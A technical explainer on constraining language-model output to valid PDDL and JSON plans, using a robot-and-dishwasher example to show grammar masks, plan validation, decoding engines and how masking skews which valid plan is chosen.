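# Constraining Language-Model Outputs to Valid PDDL and JSON for Planning

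## Plans, planning languages and the ways a plan can be wrong

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that finds sequences of actions to turn a given situation into a desired one. A planning program, or solver, takes a description of the starting situation, the goal and the available actions, and searches for a sequence that works. Since the early 2020s, researchers have also used large language models for all or part of this task. Some have the model write the plan itself, often as a list of actions in JSON (JavaScript Object Notation, a common text format for structured data). Others have the model describe the problem in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, and use a solver to find the plan.

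Another program has to read the model's output, and one missing bracket can make that output unreadable. As the model writes, constrained decoding blocks any next piece of text that would break the format. The output then parses, but it may still be a plan that can't be carried out, or a description of a different problem from the one intended.

### PDDL

A committee led by Drew McDermott of Yale University wrote PDDL in 1998 for a planning competition, so that all the entrants could work on the same problems. The manual, *PDDL* (Ghallab, Howe and colleagues, 1998), limits the language to the "physics" of a domain, meaning which facts can be true or false, which actions exist and what they change. It leaves out hints about how to search for a plan. The underlying view of action comes from STRIPS, a planner from 1971.

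A PDDL description has two parts. The domain file lists the predicates (properties and relations, such as "closed" or "inside") and the actions, each with its preconditions and effects. The problem file lists the objects, the initial state and the goal. One domain file can serve any number of problem files.

The language grew with later competitions. *PDDL papers*, a page kept by ICAPS, the main planning conference, lists the versions: after a subset in 2000, version 2.1 added numbers and actions with a duration, 2.2 added facts derived from other facts, 3.0 added preferences and constraints on the course of a plan, and 3.1, in 2008, added functions that return objects. The example below needs only the STRIPS core and types.

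### A plate and a closed dishwasher

A one-handed robot has to put a plate into a closed dishwasher. *Meta-Ctrl* (Yidou-Weng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a task of this kind to show a typical mistake, in which the model tries to put the dishes in while the door is shut. In a slightly stricter version, the robot has three actions. It can open the door if the door is closed and its hand is empty, grab the plate if its hand is empty, and put the plate in if it is holding the plate and the door is open. It has no action for putting the plate down again.

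The core of the domain file looks like this:

```
(:predicates (hand-empty) (holding ?i - item)
             (closed ?m - machine) (opened ?m - machine)
             (inside ?i - item ?m - machine))

(:action open
  :parameters (?m - machine)
  :precondition (and (hand-empty) (closed ?m))
  :effect (and (opened ?m) (not (closed ?m))))

(:action grab
  :parameters (?i - item)
  :precondition (hand-empty)
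  :effect (and (holding ?i) (not (hand-empty))))

(:action put-in
  :parameters (?i - item ?m - machine)
  :precondition (and (holding ?i) (opened ?m))
  :effect (and (inside ?i ?m) (hand-empty) (not (holding ?i))))
```

Names with a question mark are variables, and the word after the dash gives their type. A "not" inside an effect makes a fact false. *Subset of PDDL for the AIPS2000 Planning Competition* (Bacchus, 2000) removed negative preconditions from STRIPS actions. An action in that subset cannot require a door to be "not closed", so the file needs "opened" as well as "closed".

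The problem file supplies the particulars:

```
(:objects plate - item  dishwasher - machine)
(:init (hand-empty) (closed dishwasher))
(:goal (inside plate dishwasher))
```

Any fact missing from the initial state counts as false. A plan for this problem, as a JSON action list, is:

```
[{"action": "open",   "args": ["dishwasher"]},
 {"action": "grab",   "args": ["plate"]},
 {"action": "put-in", "args": ["plate", "dishwasher"]}]
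```

The JSON is only an ordered list of names. It contains no preconditions or goal, so anyone checking whether the plan works has to get the rules from another source.

Fox and Long (2003), in *PDDL2.1*, give those rules in full, including numbers, time and simultaneous actions. For a problem as simple as this one they shrink to two lines. Treat a state s as the set of facts that are true in it, and give each action a three sets: its preconditions Pre(a), the facts it makes true, Add(a), and the facts it makes false, Del(a). Then:

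- a is applicable in s when Pre(a) ⊆ s
- the next state is s′ = (s \ Del(a)) ∪ Add(a)

In words, an action applies when all its preconditions are among the current facts, and the new state comes from removing the deletes and then putting in the adds. (The order matters only if an action both deletes and adds the same fact, which then ends up true.) Here are two orderings of the same three actions:

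| | open, grab, put-in | grab, open, put-in |
|---|---|---|
| Start | hand-empty, closed | hand-empty, closed |
| After action 1 | hand-empty, opened | holding plate, closed |
| After action 2 | holding plate, opened | fails: "open" needs hand-empty |
| After action 3 | hand-empty, opened, plate inside | |

Both lists are valid JSON, but the second fails at its second step. After "grab", the plate is in the hand and the door is shut, so none of the three actions applies, and no plan that starts with "grab" can succeed.

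Fox and Long leave the result of an inapplicable action undefined. They distinguish an executable plan, in which every action applies when its turn comes, from a valid one, which is executable and also reaches the goal. Whether a mistake makes a plan non-executable or only invalid depends on where the modeller writes the condition. In the 1998 manual's own "put-in" action, for a briefcase, the requirement that the object and the briefcase be in the same place is part of the effect. If they are in different places, the action still applies but changes nothing, so the plan stays executable and misses its goal.

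### A ladder of correctness

The ways of going wrong form a rough order, from the most superficial to the hardest to check.

| What must hold | A failure in the dishwasher task | What catches it |
|---|---|---|
| The text parses | A bracket is missing from the JSON list | Parser |
| It uses declared names, with the right number and types of arguments | "put-in" names the plate but no machine | Type checker, or the solver as it loads the files |
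| Each action is applicable | grab, open, put-in | VAL (a plan validator) or a simulator |
| The goal holds at the end | open, grab | VAL or a simulator |
| The description fits the task the user meant | A domain file in which "grab" leaves the hand empty | A person, or VAL with a trusted reference file |
| The plan works in the physical world | The door is jammed | A trial on the robot, with a person watching |

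Parsing and the correct use of names are hard to separate in practice. PDDL's grammar accepts any name, and the 1998 manual adds, as a side condition, that each use of a predicate should agree with its declaration. Researchers tend to classify errors the way their tools do. Kagitha, Zhu and Zhang (2025), in *Addressing the Challenges of Planning Language Generation*, count as a syntax error anything that the solver reports as one, including undefined symbols and unbalanced parentheses. *Embodied Agent Interface* (2024), a benchmark of household tasks, also classes invented action and object names as grammar errors. So a "syntactically valid" output may have passed a check on both its names and its structure, or on its structure alone. Whether names are checked depends on the grammar or schema. One written for the JSON list above could permit only the actions "open", "grab" and "put-in", which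 the general PDDL grammar cannot do.

People make these slips as well. In the sample problem file that Fox and Long print, the line that should allow a truck to drive from Rome to Paris spells "accessible" with a single c. The truck has fuel for one trip, and its only other route goes through Berlin, so a solver that treated the misspelt word as a different predicate would report that the problem has no solution. A program that compares the word with the declared predicates finds the error immediately.

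Software for these checks has long existed. ICAPS's *Resources*, from the 2002 competition, offers a syntax checker and a validator for syntax, types and plans. Linköping University's *Troubleshooting* page directs its students to a separate parser in the VAL package for testing PDDL files on their own. A solver does some of this checking too, since it has to load the files before it can search. It can also report that no plan exists, which often means that the description contains an error.

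VAL (Howey, Long and Fox, 2004) is the standard tool for checking applicability and goal achievement. It began as support for the 2002 competition, where it checked several thousand plans. It takes a domain file, a problem file and a plan, steps through the plan with the transition rule, tests each action's preconditions, and tests the goal after the last action. A JSON plan first needs a small translation into lines such as "(open dishwasher)". When an action fails, VAL can also list the facts that would have to change. For "grab, open, put-in" that list has one entry: set hand-empty to true. VAL does not name an action that would do this, and in this kitchen no action can do it at that point, because only "put-in" frees the hand and "put-in" needs the door to be open.

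The validator could also be wrong. Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018) warn that speed optimisations in VAL's code make it hard to tell whether the code matches the official meaning of PDDL. The risk seems small for problems as simple as the dishwasher, but larger for plans with overlapping or continuous actions.

Simulators do much the same job with their own rules, and they can classify failures more finely. *Embodied Agent Interface* treats an unmet precondition as a wrong order if it held earlier, and as a missing step if it never held. "Grab, open" is therefore in the wrong order, because the hand was empty at the start, and "grab, put-in" is missing a step, because the door was never open. Trying to open the plate would be an "affordance error", meaning that the object does not allow the action. In the PDDL version above, the same attempt fails earlier, at the type check, because a plate is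 not a machine. Which check catches a mistake therefore depends partly on how much the domain file encodes in its types.

Many plans fail on applicability. Yidou-Weng and colleagues used a strict simulator to run 100 household plans from ProgPrompt, an earlier method that prompts a model with program-like examples. Sixty failed at a grab action, 21 at a put-in and 10 at a put-back. The causes were full hands, closed containers and objects out of reach, not bad formatting or invented names.

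Faithfulness, the match between the PDDL and the task the user had in mind, is harder to test, because VAL can only compare a plan with the files it receives. Suppose a model writes the domain file but leaves "(not (hand-empty))" out of the effects of "grab", so that grabbing a plate no longer fills the hand. The bad plan "grab, open, put-in" then becomes valid. A solver may return it, and VAL will accept it against the same files, but the robot will be unable to open the door because its only hand is holding the plate. This kind of omission is natural. Huang and Zhang (2024), in *On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers*, point out that someone describing how to pick up a block in ordinary language would not bother to mention that the hand is no longer empty.

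Researchers can check a model's PDDL using trusted domain and problem files that the model never sees. Huang and Zhang have the solver find a plan from the model's PDDL, then run VAL on that plan with the trusted files. This catches harmful errors without requiring the model's files to match the trusted ones, since the same domain can be written in many ways. In *Planetarium* (2024), a benchmark for translating descriptions into PDDL, GPT-4o (OpenAI's main model at the time) produced files that were valid and looked right in 94.4% of cases, but only 24.8% were correct. Outside a benchmark there is usually no trusted file, so a person has to read the PDDL.

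Finally, a plan that passes every symbolic test can still fail in the physical world if the picture of the scene or the model of the actions is wrong. Yidou-Weng and colleagues ran three tasks 20 times each on a tabletop robot arm. Their method produced a valid plan in all 60 runs, and 51 runs succeeded. The other nine failed at perception or when the arm carried out the movement.

### How a language model writes

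A language model does not produce actions, or lines of PDDL, as units. It produces tokens, which are pieces of text, often a word or part of a word. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, based on the prompt and on everything written so far. The software around it picks one, either the most probable or by a weighted random draw, adds it to the text and repeats. Llama 3 8B, a small open model in the Meta-Ctrl experiments, chooses from about 128,000 tokens each time. The probability of a whole output x₁ … xₙ is the product of the steps:

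p(x₁ … xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

Suppose the model has written the JSON list up to the quotation mark that opens the first action name, and gives "grab" a probability of 0.6 and "open" 0.3 (the numbers are invented). Choosing "grab" ruins the plan, although the text will still be correctly formatted. A grammar mask, which sets the probability of every format-breaking token to zero, can't prevent this because the format allows both words. Preconditions are also awkward to enforce because they apply to whole actions, while the model assigns probabilities to fragments of actions. In the median household task that Yidou-Weng and colleagues analyse, about eight actions take up about 43 tokens.

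### Planner and formalizer

A model in the planner role writes the plan itself, like the JSON list above. In the formalizer role it writes PDDL, and a solver computes the plan. *LLMs as Planning Modelers* (Tantakoun, Zhu and Muise, 2025), a survey of about 80 papers, calls the second role "modeler" and also mentions systems in which the language model only guides a solver's search. Formalizers differ in how much they write. Many studies supply the domain file and ask for the problem file or only its goal. Huang and Zhang ask for both files and supply only the names and parameters of the actions, because the model could not otherwise determine what the robot can do.

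The model's role affects which mistakes are likely. A planner can go wrong at any level, and it relies on the model's own judgement to satisfy the preconditions and reach the goal. A formalizer leaves that part to a solver. A sound solver returns only plans that are valid for the files it receives, but those files may be wrong. *PDDLCoder* (2026), which presents a recent formalizer, adds that without an explicit description of the problem, there is no reliable basis for checking a plan before execution.

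Whether a model gives better plans as a planner or as a formalizer seems to depend on the model. Huang and Zhang tested models on 100 problems from BlocksWorld, a standard domain about stacking blocks. As a formalizer, GPT-4o wrote solvable PDDL for 64 of them, and 60 of the resulting plans were correct. As a planner, it got 33 right. When the researchers replaced all the names with nonsense words, GPT-4o solved none as a planner and 70 as a formalizer, so as a planner it had probably relied on familiar vocabulary. The formalizer's advantage did not extend to o3-mini, a model that OpenAI trained to reason before answering and that already planned well. DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, did better as a planner on the more complex problems.

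Newer results do not favour formalizers in general either. PDDLCoder produced applicable plans for 89.6% of its test problems, while planners reached up to 74.5% and adapted versions of earlier formalizers only 45.3%. PDDLCoder writes its files, tests them with external tools and revises them, so the checking may matter more than being a formalizer. *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers* (2026) also reports that standard formalizers get worse when a short description expands into a large problem. For example, "Load all forty plates" is four words, but the problem file needs forty objects and forty goal facts.

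## How a grammar restricts each token a model writes

Before the model writes each token, software works out which tokens could still lead to a complete, valid output and blocks all the others. This keeps the output in the right format without changing the model itself.

### From a schema to a mask

The user first writes down the format. For JSON this is usually a JSON Schema, which lists the keys of an object, the type of each value and, where needed, the permitted values (an "enum"). For PDDL or a programming language it is a grammar, a set of rules that build larger pieces of text from smaller ones. Software can turn a schema into a grammar, so one example will do for both. This grammar describes JSON plans for the dishwasher task:

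```
plan    ::= '[' step (', ' step)* ']'
step    ::= '{"action": "open", "args": [' machine ']}'
          | '{"action": "grab", "args": [' item ']}'
          | '{"action": "put-in", "args": [' item ', ' machine ']}'
item    ::= '"plate"'
machine ::= '"dishwasher"'
```

The bar separates alternatives, and the star allows any number of repetitions, including none.

The software compiles these rules into an automaton, which is a set of states with a rule for moving from one to the next as each character arrives. Once the text reads `[{"action": "`, for instance, the automaton is in a state where the next character has to be "o", "g" or "p". In some states, called accepting states, the text may end. *Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation* (2025) calls a state live if some path leads from it to an accepting state, and dead if none does. Write V for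 the vocabulary and δ*(q, w) for the state that the automaton reaches from q after reading every character of the token w. The allowed tokens in state q are then:

V_valid(q) = {w ∈ V : δ*(q, w) is live}

The mask allows a token if some continuation could still complete the text under the grammar. It allows the end-of-output token only in an accepting state.

Generation repeats five steps:

1. The model gives each token a probability.
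2. The software finds the allowed set for the current state.
3. It sets every other probability to zero and divides the remaining ones by their sum, so that they add up to one again.
4. It picks one of the tokens that are left.
5. It moves the automaton forward by the characters of that token.

If Z(x) is the total probability of the allowed tokens after the text x, the third step gives an allowed token w the new probability p(w | x) / Z(x).

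Take the moment from the last section when the model is about to name its first action. The table adds three other words to "grab" and "open" (the numbers are again invented):

| Next token | Model | Allowed? | After the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| grab | 0.60 | yes | 0.645 |
| open | 0.30 | yes | 0.323 |
| pick | 0.05 | no | 0 |
| put | 0.03 | yes | 0.032 |
| close | 0.02 | no | 0 |

The probabilities of the allowed tokens add up to 0.93, so the software divides each of them by 0.93. The token "put" is still allowed because "put-in" starts with it, and if the model picks it, the next token will have to start with a hyphen. The mask has removed two actions that the robot doesn't have, but it has also made "grab", which ruins the plan, slightly more likely.

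### Nested brackets and the PDDL grammar

Brackets in this plan grammar nest to a fixed depth, so a finite number of states is enough to track them. PDDL goals can nest without limit, with an "and" inside a "not" inside another "and", and the parser must track which brackets are still open. Engines can do this with a pushdown automaton, which has states and a stack. It adds an entry to the stack when a nested piece begins and removes it when the piece ends. Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2024) point out in *XGrammar* that JSON without a schema also needs a stack, because it allows lists inside lists to any depth.

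Kovacs published the syntax of PDDL 3.1 in 2011 in BNF (Backus–Naur form, the usual notation for grammars). Kagitha and colleagues translated it into a form that an LALR(1) parser can run, and used it to mask a model's output. A parser of this type reads from left to right and decides what to do by looking one symbol ahead. Much simplified, the rules for a goal look like this:

```
goal : "(" ":goal" cond ")"
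cond : "(" NAME term* ")"
     | "(" "and" cond* ")"
     | "(" "not" cond ")"
term : NAME | VARIABLE
NAME : a letter, then letters, digits, "-" or "_"
```

Translating the published BNF takes some care. It contains templates such as "typed list of x", which the translator has to write out for each kind of x. Some of its rules apply only if the domain file declares a feature such as typing. The keyword "and" also fits the pattern for NAME, so it needs priority over NAME. Otherwise, `(and plate)` would parse as a fact with the predicate "and".

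The rule for NAME is what lets undeclared names through. Suppose the model has written `(:goal (inside plate` and is about to continue. The table shows what happens under the general grammar and under one for this problem only:

| Next token | Model | General PDDL grammar | Grammar for this problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| " dishwasher" | 0.70 | 0.737 | 1 |
| " cupboard" | 0.15 | 0.158 | 0 |
| ")" | 0.10 | 0.105 | 0 |
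| "," | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

The general grammar removes only the comma. It still accepts the reference to a cupboard, which the problem doesn't define, and `(inside plate)`, which lacks an argument. Kagitha and colleagues write that their masked files had no syntax errors "by definition". That is true of brackets and keywords, but it can't be true of undefined symbols, which they also count as syntax errors.

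The grammar for this problem spells out the names:

```
goal    : "(:goal " fact ")"
fact    : "(inside " item " " machine ")"
        | "(holding " item ")"
        | "(opened " machine ")"
        | "(closed " machine ")"
        | "(hand-empty)"
item    : "plate"
machine : "dishwasher"
```

A short program can generate such a grammar from the domain file and the list of objects, with one alternative for each predicate and one rule for each type. The mask then enforces the second level described in the last section, which requires declared names with the right arguments. The grammar also stays small, since a second machine doubles the number of possible "inside" facts but adds only one word to the grammar.

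This works only if the names are known before the model starts writing. If the model also writes the domain file, it makes up the names as it goes, and a context-free grammar, the kind used here, cannot require a later name to match an earlier one. One way around this is to have the model write the declarations first, use ordinary code to extract the names, and then have the model write the rest under a grammar that includes them. Even then, the model could write a goal that is valid PDDL but wrong for the task, such as `(:goal (holding plate))`.

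### Tokens that do not line up with the grammar

A grammar divides text into symbols such as names, keywords and brackets, but a model's tokens follow other boundaries. *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models* (Willard and Louf, 2023), which introduced the Outlines engine, gives a Python example in which the single token "oo(" finishes the function name "foo" and opens its argument list. PDDL has many such cases, because a run of closing brackets is often one token. At the end of a problem file, after `(:goal (inside plate dishwasher`, three brackets are open: one for the fact, one for the goal and one for the file. The grammar therefore allows the tokens "))" and ")))" here, but not "))))". To check this, an engine has to look several levels down the stack.

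According to Dong and colleagues, the Outlines engine checked only the most recent symbol when it handled full grammars, so it could misjudge a token that spans several symbols. A token can also contain only part of a character, such as half of an accented letter, so XGrammar's automaton reads bytes.

The same text can also split into tokens in several ways. "Dishwasher" might be one token, or "dish" and "washer", or ten single letters. The automaton treats these splits alike, but the model was trained mostly on one of them, and an unusual split can lead to worse predictions. Blocking a token can also make predictions worse. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) gives a made-up example in which a model is about to answer "89,000", but the mask forbids the comma and the model writes "890000" instead of "89000".

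Awkward splits are especially likely where fixed text meets text from the model. The Guidance engine handles them with "token healing", which removes the last token before the join and lets the model choose a new one that begins with the same characters. On three reasoning tasks with short JSON answers, the model scored about three percentage points higher with Guidance than without a mask. Geng and colleagues suspect that token healing is the reason.

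A length limit can leave the output invalid, because the mask guarantees only that the text so far can still be completed. If generation stops early, the result may be half a plan with no closing bracket. A grammar also doesn't make the model finish. JSON allows any amount of whitespace between symbols, and OpenAI's *Structured outputs* warns that in the company's older JSON mode, a model whose prompt doesn't ask for JSON may produce whitespace until it reaches the limit. The star in the plan grammar above similarly lets the model add steps for ever. Setting a maximum number of steps prevents this, provided the length limit leaves room for that many. A program that reads the output should still check why generation stopped.

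### What a mask costs, and how the engines differ

The obvious way to build a mask is to test every token in the vocabulary against the grammar. Dong and colleagues found that this took 65.8 milliseconds per mask with a plain pushdown automaton and Llama 3.1's vocabulary. The model needed about 6 milliseconds per token in their tests, so masking would take up most of the time.

Before generation starts, Outlines finds, for each token, every state from which the automaton could read it, and stores the results in an index from states to allowed tokens. During generation it only looks up the current state, which takes about the same time however large the vocabulary is. Willard and Louf illustrate this with a pattern for decimal numbers and a toy vocabulary of "A", ".", "42", ".2" and "1". At the start, the index rules out only "A". After ".2", it allows only "42" and "1", because the number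 already has its decimal point.

A stack can grow without limit, so a complete index of its configurations is impossible. XGrammar instead divides up the vocabulary. Most tokens stay within the current grammar rule, and XGrammar can check them using only the top of the stack. A token that runs past the end of the rule, like "))", has to be checked against the whole stack. For JSON and Llama 3.1, only 1,134 tokens need this second check, less than 1% of the vocabulary. XGrammar reduces that number to 120 by working out in advance which characters could follow each rule. It stores the results for the other tokens and checks only these few during generation. Together with other optimizations, this cuts the time per mask from 65.8 to 0.018 milliseconds. The processor computes the mask while the graphics card runs the model, so masking added at most 0.2 milliseconds per token to the total.

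Preparing a grammar also takes time. This hardly matters if thousands of requests share one schema, but software agents often have different tools available from one request to the next. Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *XGrammar-2* by drawing 100 tools at random from a pool of 1,908 for each of 100 requests. No complete grammar came up twice, but about 80% of the parts did. XGrammar-2 therefore stores masks for parts of grammars and reuses them in other grammars. It computes most masks only when generation reaches the states that need them. It also compresses repetition rules such as "between 1 and 500 items", which would otherwise need a separate state for each count.

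On a large collection of JSON schemas, these changes reduced the average preparation time from about 5 seconds to 5 milliseconds. They also raised the average time per mask from 0.05 to 0.13 milliseconds, because the engine computes some masks during generation, but this is still short compared with the time the model takes to run. The design should suit grammars for single planning problems well, because the object names change with each problem while the shape of a step stays the same.

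XGrammar-2 can also leave the mask off until the model writes a particular tag, and then apply that tag's grammar. A model could write its reasoning in ordinary prose and then write its plan under a mask.

Guidance computes its masks during generation and needs almost no preparation. It also saves time by skipping the model wherever the grammar allows only one continuation. In the plan grammar above, once the model has chosen "open", the rest of the step is fixed, and Guidance could fill it in without running the model.

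| Engine | How it parses | When it computes masks | Main drawback in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlines | Finite automaton, with an extension for nested grammars | Before generation | Takes seconds to prepare a schema |
| XGrammar | Pushdown automaton | Mostly before generation | Slow to prepare when the grammar changes with every request |
| XGrammar-2 | Earley parser (a method that copes better with ambiguous grammars) | When generation first reaches a state | Masks take longer in states it has not met before |
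| Guidance | Earley parser | During generation | Over 1 millisecond per token in one tool-calling test |

Speed comparisons between engines need some caution. Willard and Louf found their own engine, Outlines, faster than Guidance, and Dong and colleagues found their engine, XGrammar, faster than Outlines. Geng and colleagues then found Guidance faster than XGrammar, using a benchmark hosted by the Guidance project, while Li and colleagues found their own XGrammar-2 faster than Guidance's engine. The engines were also changing quickly, so each result applies to the particular versions tested.

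### How much of a schema the engines enforce

Geng and colleagues collected 9,558 real schemas, from function signatures to configuration files, and tested six engines on most of them. A small Llama model wrote one output for each schema, and they checked it with an ordinary validator. The table covers function signatures, which are the schemas in the collection most like a JSON plan, and hard GitHub schemas with 100 to 500 fields each. The times are medians for the function signatures.

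| | Preparation | Time per token | Valid output, function signatures | Valid output, hard schemas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | none | 15.4 ms | 90% | 13% |
| Guidance | under 0.01 s | 6.4 ms | 96% | 41% |
| llama.cpp | 0.05 s | 30.0 ms | 95% | 39% |
| Outlines | 3.48 s | 30.3 ms | 95% | 3% |
| XGrammar | not comparable | not comparable | 93% | 28% |
| OpenAI | not measured | not measured | 89% | 9% |

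(XGrammar ran on different software, where it took 67 milliseconds per token and Guidance 37. OpenAI's interface used OpenAI's own model, so its percentages aren't strictly comparable with the others.)

Guidance was more than twice as fast as the model without a mask, because it skipped generating the fixed text. The mask made little difference to validity for simple schemas, since even a small model got 90% right without one. No engine produced valid output for even half of the hard schemas.

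An engine can fail by rejecting a schema or by accepting it and then ignoring part of it. OpenAI's interface accepted only 9% of the hard schemas, but every output for those was valid. XGrammar accepted 69%, but only 41% of those led to valid output. Users know when an engine rejects a schema, but if it ignores part of one, they may wrongly believe the output is guaranteed to match. Timeouts also count as failures in this test, and they account for most of the poor results for Outlines.

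Geng and colleagues tested engines on the official JSON Schema test suite, which has valid and invalid examples for 45 categories of features. They call an engine under-constrained if it lets an invalid example through, and over-constrained if it blocks a valid one. XGrammar was under-constrained in 38 categories and Guidance in one. Guidance failed to compile some schemas in 25 categories, compared with three for XGrammar. The tested versions date from around the start of 2025, and the gaps may have narrowed since. Running a normal validator on the finished output takes almost no time and catches any invalid output the engine let through.

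### What commercial interfaces support

The large providers also accept JSON Schemas, and each supports its own subset. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* and OpenAI's guide differed in late 2026 on several points that matter for plans:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of permitted values | Yes, up to 1,000 values per schema | Yes, but capitalisation may differ |
| Recursive structures | Yes | No |
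| Minimum and maximum for numbers | Yes | No |
| Number of items in a list | Minimum and maximum | Only a minimum of 0 or 1 |
| Optional fields | No, but a field can be null | Yes, up to 24 |

Both return an error if a schema uses an unsupported feature. Google's Gemini API has added support for recursion, numeric limits and "prefixItems", which sets a separate rule for each position in a list, according to Google's *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API*. Amazon's Bedrock service first checks that each schema uses only the features it supports, according to AWS's *Structured output*.

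OpenAI requires the outermost element of a plan schema to be an object, so the list of actions has to go inside one, for example under the key "plan". Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic lists "prefixItems" among its supported features, so their masks can't require the item to come before the machine in a step like `"args": ["plate", "dishwasher"]`. Named fields, such as `"item": "plate", "machine": "dishwasher"`, avoid the problem. With Anthropic's interface, the schema also can't cap the number of steps.

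The order of the keys also matters, because the model writes from left to right. If "args" came before "action", the model would have to choose the objects before the action. OpenAI and Google keep the schema's order, while Anthropic moves required fields ahead of optional ones.

Anthropic also says the output may not match the schema if the model refuses the request or hits the length limit. The model may also return a permitted value with different capitalization, typically after a space. Anthropic recommends ignoring case when comparing values, so two objects in a planning problem shouldn't have names that differ only in capitalization. Very complex schemas may fail to compile within the 180-second limit.

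### Constraints that are too loose or too strict

Computer scientists use the more general terms *unsound* and *incomplete* for under- and over-constrained masks. *ChopChop* (Nagy, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) defines soundness and completeness for any check that decides whether to keep an unfinished text. A check is sound if every text it accepts can still become a valid output, and complete if it accepts every text that can. An unsound check lets the model run into dead ends, or finish an invalid output if nothing examines the result. An incomplete check rules out some valid outputs.

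Both definitions depend on whether the text so far can be extended into a valid output. Nagy and colleagues give the example of writing a sum of odd numbers with an even total. "1+2" seems to break the rule, but it could continue as "1+221", so a complete check has to accept it. No continuation can make "1+2+" valid, so a sound check rejects it. Similarly, "dish" is not an object in the dishwasher problem, but a mask that blocked it might prevent the model from writing "dishwasher".

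A check can be both sound and complete for context-free grammars, but often not for rules about meaning. ChopChop can also restrict a model to programs with correct types in a subset of the programming language TypeScript, and no check for that task can be both. Nagy and colleagues chose a complete check that sometimes accepts a beginning that cannot be extended to a valid program, so they test each finished program before returning it.

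When the software picks tokens at random, a complete mask never lowers the probability of a valid output. The mask divides the probability of each allowed token by Z(x), which is never more than one, and the probability of a whole output is the product of its token probabilities. Some valid outputs may gain much more than others. An incomplete mask gives some valid outputs a probability of zero, perhaps including the one the model would most likely have written.

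Both small grammars in this section are incomplete, which is an easy mistake to make. The plan grammar requires a space after each colon, although JSON doesn't. The problem-specific grammar has no "and", so it blocks `(:goal (and (inside plate dishwasher)))`, which is valid PDDL and means the same as the version without "and". A model trained on thousands of goals starting with "(and" then has to write a goal it would be less likely to produce without the constraint.

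There is some evidence that models write worse code when constraints reject too many valid programs. In *Language Models Need Some Space* (Cesario, 2026), a student project presented at a programming-languages conference, models under such constraints became significantly worse at doing what the user wanted and at writing code that worked. Cesario's explanation is that the model has learned one version of the language and the constraint enforces a narrower one. Cesario proposes bringing the two versions closer together while still rejecting invalid programs, for instance by preparing the training data differently or by designing languages with fewer ways to write the same thing.

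The study was about program code, and the effect may not hold for PDDL. If it does, a PDDL grammar should accept every way of writing a goal that the solver accepts, and a later program should convert the goals to one standard form.

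## How masking changes which valid output is chosen

When a mask raises the probability of some valid outputs more than others, the largest increases can be for outputs that the model would almost never write without the mask.

### Two ways to leave out invalid outputs

The simplest way to get only valid outputs is to let the model write freely, throw away whatever doesn't parse and try again. This is rejection sampling. It keeps the model's preferences among the valid outputs: if one valid plan was ten times as likely as another, it still is after the invalid ones have gone. Write p(y) for the probability that the model writes the output y, and C for the total probability of all valid outputs. Once the invalid outputs are gone, a valid y has the probability

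p(y | valid) = p(y) / C

A mask divides at every token instead, by the total probability of the allowed tokens (Zₜ at step t). It therefore produces y with the probability

m(y) = p(y) / (Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Zₙ)

Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, call the first kind of division global and the second local. C is the same number for every valid output, while the product of the Zs depends on the path through the text. The two formulas agree only if every valid output has the same product, for instance when the model gives no probability to forbidden tokens, so that every Z is 1.

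The dishwasher task shows how far apart they can be. Suppose the model starts its plan with "grab" (call this A) with probability 0.9, or with "open" (B) with probability 0.1, and treat everything after that as a single step. After "grab", the model nearly always goes on to put the plate down again, to free the hand for the door. The robot has no such action, so the grammar forbids it, and the probability of a valid continuation is only 0.01. After "open" it is 0.9, and the result is the correct plan. As before, any plan that starts with "grab" is wrong. (The numbers are invented.)

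| | Free sampling | Masking | Free sampling, invalid outputs discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| "open …", correct | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.09 / 0.099 ≈ 0.91 |
| "grab …", valid but wrong | 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 | 0.9 | 0.009 / 0.099 ≈ 0.09 |
| Doesn't parse | 0.901 | 0 | 0 |

At the first step the grammar allows both words, so Z₁ is 1 and the mask changes nothing. At the second step, the mask divides the probabilities of the allowed tokens by 0.01 after "grab" and by 0.9 after "open". This makes the wrong plan a hundred times as likely and the correct one only about a tenth more likely. Always taking the most probable token doesn't help, because the software then picks "grab" every time and the mask forces the model to finish a plan that can't work.

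### The missing quantity

A better first choice would take into account how likely each word is to lead to a valid output. Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, give the exact rule. After the text x, the next token w should have a probability proportional to

p(w | x) · c(xw)

where c(xw) is the probability that the model, writing freely from that point, ends up with a valid output. They call it "expected future grammaticality". In the example, c is 0.01 after "grab" and 0.9 after "open", so "open" gets 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.009), or 91%, at the very first token. A mask uses a crude version of c, in which every value above zero counts as 1.

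It is usually infeasible to calculate c exactly, because c is the sum of the model's probabilities over every possible continuation, and there is no shortcut for computing that sum with a neural network. All the corrections described below either estimate c or avoid the need to calculate it.

Park and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a grammar that accepts only 00000 and the five-digit binary strings that start with 1. They asked Mixtral 8x7B, an open model, for a binary string ending in 1. Without a mask, about 90% of its strings ended in 1. With the mask, only 30% did, because the model started with 0 about half the time and could then only write 00000. In *The Parser Already Knows*, Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) calculate the probabilities under the same grammar for a model that picks its digits at random. Each of the 17 valid strings should then have a probability of 1/17, but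 masking gives 00000 a probability of 1/2.

The distortion also occurs with speculative decoding, a common way to speed up generation by having a small model draft several tokens and a large one check them. Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026) prove in *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* that speculative decoding with a mask still samples from the locally normalised distribution. With Qwen3-8B and grammars of balanced brackets, the gap between the two distributions reached 0.996, where 1 means no overlap. PDDL also depends on balanced brackets, but it contains much else that could make the gap smaller.

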